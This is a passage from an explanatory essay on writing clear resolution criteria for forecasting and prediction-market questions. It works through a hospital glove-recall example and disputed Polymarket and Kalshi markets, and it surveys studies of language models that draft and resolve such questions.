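All these calculations treat the errors as independent, which is least plausible when the instruction is ambiguous. If the officer counts a dented box as damaged packaging and the model doesn't, the model will reject every note about a dented box. Reading more notes won't average out these errors. The officer would do better to look at a few rejected notes and rewrite the instruction.

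## Resolution criteria in forecasting questions

Forecasting platforms also depend on instructions in ordinary language, and people can lose money or reputation over how someone reads them. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless-taxi company. "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. Forecasters therefore keep the short question as a headline and add resolution criteria, the written rules for which outcome counts as having happened.

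Resolution criteria usually set a deadline, define the important words, name the sources that will settle the question, cover borderline cases and specify who decides. Metaculus, a platform that scores people's probability forecasts for accuracy, compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful forecasters understand the criteria differently, at least one may get a bad score through no fault of their own. Their forecasts are also less useful to everyone else, because they answer different questions.

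### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the whole future could tell whether its criteria were met without asking what the writer meant. In a version from decision analysis, this clairvoyant knows every fact but has no judgement, and so could count the soldiers who crossed a border but could not decide whether the crossing amounted to a war.

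"Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails the test because countries now rarely declare war and often call their actions "special military operations" instead. "Will the US decline as a world power?" also fails, and Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

The officer's question, "Did a recalled supplier ship to a hospital with an outbreak?", also fails the clairvoyant test. A clairvoyant who knew about every delivery and infection would still have to ask which recalls count and how many infections make an outbreak.

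### The officer's question, clause by clause

Suppose the officer wants a forecast for early 2027. The headline could be "Will a recalled supplier ship gloves to a hospital with an outbreak by 31 March 2027?", with these criteria:

| Clause | Misunderstanding it prevents |
|---|---|
| The delivery arrives and the outbreak begins between 1 January and 31 March 2027. | A delivery from three years ago counts. |
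| A "recalled supplier" is a company with gloves on the national regulator's recall list on the day of the delivery. | A company with faulty wheelchair brakes counts. |
| The delivery includes gloves from a recalled batch. | Safe gloves from the same company count. |
| "Ship" means that the gloves reach the hospital. | An order or a cancelled delivery counts. |
| Gloves that arrive through a wholesaler count as the manufacturer's. | Only direct deliveries count. |
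| An "outbreak" is three or more linked infections on the regional health authority's register. | Each hospital applies its own definition. |
| The outbreak begins at the same hospital, within 30 days after the delivery. | The gloves go to one hospital and the outbreak is at another, or the infections came first. |
| The sources are the recall list, the register and the delivery records of the region's 12 hospitals, as they stand on 30 April 2027. | A correction in June reopens the question. |
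| If a hospital's records are missing, the region's infection-control committee checks the paper delivery notes. If those are missing too and no other hospital qualifies, it annuls the question. | A missing record counts as no delivery. |
| The committee decides, and it does not consider what caused the infections. | A "yes" means that the gloves caused the outbreak. |

Most of these clauses could become conditions in an SQL query if the database had the right columns. A person would still have to look for paper delivery notes and decide whether the question had failed.

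A clairvoyant could probably answer this version without asking for clarification, but it has a serious flaw. Suppose contaminated gloves arrive on 10 January, patients fall ill on 20 January, and the regulator recalls the gloves on 1 February as a result. The question resolves "no" because the gloves were not under recall on the day of the delivery, even though this is probably the kind of delivery the officer fears most. Changing the second clause to "on the recall list by 31 March" would fix the flaw, but someone would have to anticipate this case to make the change.

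The headline is misleading too. It suggests that the outbreak comes before the delivery, while the criteria require the opposite order.

### Three disputes over wording

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if the answer is "yes" and nothing if it is "no", so the price is roughly the probability that traders assign to "yes". Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, settles its questions through a system called UMA, which Kota (2026) describes in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the proposal stands. Otherwise, the holders of UMA's crypto token vote. The vote determines which answer counts as correct, and those who voted for a different answer lose some of their tokens, so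 voters have a financial incentive to vote the way they expect others to.

In 2025 Polymarket asked, "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The answer would be "yes" if, according to "a consensus of credible reporting", the Ukrainian president was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The criteria did not define "suit". In June Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the outfit had no tie or that its parts didn't match. A UMA community member quoted by DL News argued that the traders' opinions were irrelevant, because the answer depended on whether the media believed it was a suit.

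The first proposed outcome was "yes". After repeated disputes, the token holders voted three times, and each time between 92% and 95% of the voting power went against "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market resolved "no" on 8 July, with a total trading volume of $242 million. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, and that more than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the market should have been settled. By then the photographs were public and the deadline had passed, so about $138 million of the trading was effectively a bet on how the token holders would vote.

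Some traders complained that a few large holders controlled the result, which UMA's co-founder denied. An earlier case gave them reason to worry. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US. The market resolved "yes" even though the two countries had not reached an agreement, after one large holder cast a substantial number of votes.

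A definition doesn't always prevent a dispute. Polymarket's contract on a US invasion of Venezuela required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026, US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in a raid that killed 75 people, and President Trump said the US would "run" the country. According to Quartz, traders had bet more than $10.5 million on the contract. Polymarket clarified that the raid alone did not qualify, and the price fell below 5 cents on the dollar. The market settled as "No", according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*. The contract's wording seems to support this ruling, but many people would call the raid an invasion, and the criterion depends on intent, which reporters cannot observe.

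In the third case, nobody disputed what had happened. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange whose own staff settle its questions, had a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. Traders who had bet on a departure expected to be paid, but Kalshi paused the market for a review. Michigan Public (2026) explains that US law forbids trades on death and war, and reports that more than $54 million was traded on the market.

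Kalshi pointed to a "death carveout", an exception for a leader who dies in office. According to Slashdot's *Prediction Market 'Kalshi' Sued for Not Paying $54 Million*, the company said it had spent millions of dollars reimbursing net losses. CP24 (2026) reports that customers filed a class action over the $54 million on 5 March. They argued that the contract clearly covered a departure for any reason, including death, and that Kalshi had invoked the exception only after the killing. Polymarket's equivalent market closed with much less controversy, according to DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt*.

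Metaculus also forbids questions about whether a particular person will die, and suggests asking instead when that person will "no longer serve". Because death is one way of leaving office, the criteria have to specify whether death counts.

### How often questions fail

Wen and colleagues found that 558 of the 140,582 events on Polymarket in October 2025, or 0.4%, were disputed. These had a total trading volume of $972 million, about a quarter of which came from the suit market. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Kota reports that about 1.5% of proposed outcomes were disputed, but one market can have several proposed outcomes.

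The rate on Metaculus looks much higher. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the platform has annulled about 8% of its questions. This doesn't mean that its questions are worse, because a dispute on Polymarket happens only if someone objects, whereas Metaculus' administrators can annul a flawed question themselves. Metaculus questions also cover the distant future, so their assumptions have more time to fail.

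The platform resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" if the question is unclear even though the facts are known. Administrators can change a resolution if they later discover that it was wrong. Clarifying a question while it is open is harder, because changing its meaning is unfair to people who have already submitted forecasts.

It is hard to predict which questions will be disputed. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from unclear or changing facts rather than unclear wording. Another possible explanation is that vague wording is harmless until a borderline event occurs. If Zelenskyy had worn military clothing all summer, nobody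 would have needed a definition of "suit". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's US platform would go "live" that year. The word became a problem only when the company opened the platform to a small group of testers.

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) scores how specific each contract is at launch. A contract gets one point each for a named source, a date and a number, and loses points for vague phrases such as "credible reporting", the standard of proof in the suit market.

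### Language models as question writers and judges

Good forecasting questions take people a long time to write, so Bosse and colleagues built a system of language-model agents to write them. One agent reads a news article or a company forecast, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another adds precise criteria, and others check whether each question is worth asking, clear and possible to resolve automatically. The system keeps only questions that get the top rating on all three points. In autumn 2025, it produced 14,073 drafts and kept 1,499. Without the web search, the models wrote questions about events that organisers had already postponed and named sources that didn't exist.

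An expert forecaster later resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found that three should be annulled. The named source did not publish the required data for two of them, and a US government shutdown had stopped data collection for the third. Bosse and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 3.9%, about half of Metaculus' historical rate. However, the plausible range is 1.1% to 8.4%, and their questions were about events less than three months away, so the comparison is weak evidence that the models write better questions.

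Other experts read and judged 149 of the questions. They accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. One reason this rate is higher than 3.9% may be that flawed questions often resolve without trouble.

Checks before publication can also compare a question's title with its resolution criteria. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, GPT-4o filtered out questions whose title did not fit the detailed text.

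Bosse and colleagues' system also resolves its questions. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro look for the answer, and the system uses Claude Opus 4.5 if they disagree. Compared with the expert, the system was wrong on four of the 100 questions, reversing the answer on two and missing an annulment on the other two. It annulled only five of all 1,499 questions, although a failure rate of 3.9% implies nearly 60. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

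Questions about things that didn't happen were especially hard. One was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents found no reports that it had, and resolved the question incorrectly. In effect, they applied the closed-world assumption to the web. This is reasonable for an event that newspapers would report widely, such as a US attack on Greenland, but not for a few new entries in a government database.

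Kota tested three cheaper models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving all of them the same search results. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. When the models could read each other's arguments and change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from right answers to wrong ones that other models had given confidently. The models were unanimous and confident on 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of those answers were right. That leaves about 71% accuracy on the remaining questions, and Kota would send those to people.

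Wen and colleagues asked models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best model agreed with UMA's final ruling on 89.6% of them. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but the models had web access, so some may have found the result. Agreement with UMA also doesn't show that a model interpreted the criteria correctly. For example, a model that classified Zelenskyy's outfit as a suit would have counted as wrong even if its reasons were good.

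### Forecasting the event or the ruling

Forecasters who want a good score have to predict the ruling, including any mistakes in it. Suppose an event has a probability of 1%, and the people who resolve the question have a 2% chance of getting it wrong, whichever answer is right. The probability that the question resolves "yes" is

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

The best forecast is therefore three times the probability of the event, and two-thirds of that forecast comes from mistaken rulings. The same error rate makes no difference for an event with a probability of 50%, and it distorts forecasts of rare disasters most.

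A resolution can also follow the criteria correctly and still not match what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one in time, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved "no". In other cases, the operator's choice of source decides the outcome. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded one market from its betting experiment because the answer depended on which of several rankings of AI models the operator used, and these rankings can disagree on the same day.

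*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a market on Iran with a 30 April deadline. The price of "yes" fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet did not meet the criterion, but the market resolved to "yes". One statistical method classed traders who bet on "no" as unskilled, although they had correctly followed the public facts and only misjudged how someone would apply the rule.

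A world model trained or tested on resolved questions is rewarded for predicting rulings, much as a language model trained on ordinary text is rewarded for predicting what people write. Metaculus distinguishes between questions about what a source publishes and questions that use the source only to approximate the truth, but acknowledges that it is often unclear which kind was intended. The plan for Scientist AI makes the same distinction between "source S said X" and X itself. A developer could label each resolved question as one kind or the other before using it.

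Resolution criteria and formal queries can both precisely specify the wrong thing. The clause that excludes gloves recalled after delivery would cause the same error as a condition in SQL. The officer is more likely to notice the problem in English, although few non-experts reliably catch such mismatches in any form. A database would return only "no", but a committee that sees the contaminated gloves can also report that the criteria don't match what the question was meant to ask.

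Either decision by the committee has a drawback, however. If it counts the gloves, it changes the question after people have answered it, and forecasters who read the criteria carefully lose to those who read only the headline. If it follows the text, the published answer misleads everyone who sees only the headline. Adding clauses reduces the need for judgement, but fewer people read the longer criteria. One commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* adds that many people would not bother to ask questions if every question had to be as precise as those on Metaculus.

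A world model could help here by giving one probability for the headline, as most people would understand it, and another for the criteria. If the officer got 4% for the headline and 1% for the criteria, the difference would be a reason to reread the criteria before relying on either number.

### Questions that no source will settle

Some questions can't have good resolution criteria because no future record will contain the answer. One example is "Would the outbreak have happened without the gloves?" Even a clairvoyant who knew everything that ever happens wouldn't know what would have happened without them.

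The usual remedy is to ask a related question that a source can settle. The officer could ask whether a laboratory will find the same strain of bacteria in unopened boxes of gloves and in patients. A match would be good evidence that the gloves were involved, but the hospital might have had an outbreak without them.

Metaculus offers conditional questions, which ask for the probability of one event if another happens. The officer could ask one question about infections if the hospital keeps its glove supplier and another about infections if it switches, but Metaculus would score only one and annul the other. The answers also don't show the effect of switching, because a hospital may switch when infections are already rising. Switching would then go along with more infections even if the new gloves were safer.

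For its most important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council of one or more named people whose decision is final. This guarantees a ruling, but forecasters then have to predict what those people will think. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes to score this kind of prediction explicitly, by supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict each other's judgements on topics that resist objective scoring, such as long-range scenarios. These tests give feedback within weeks instead of decades, but they give no credit to a forecaster who avoids a common mistake unless that forecaster also predicts that the others will make it.

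A formal query doesn't need a source. With a causal model, an engine can compute the probability that the outbreak would have happened without the gloves, and that number follows exactly from the model. But nobody can check it against an outcome. The officer can only look at how well the model has done on questions that did resolve, and hope it is as reliable on this one.
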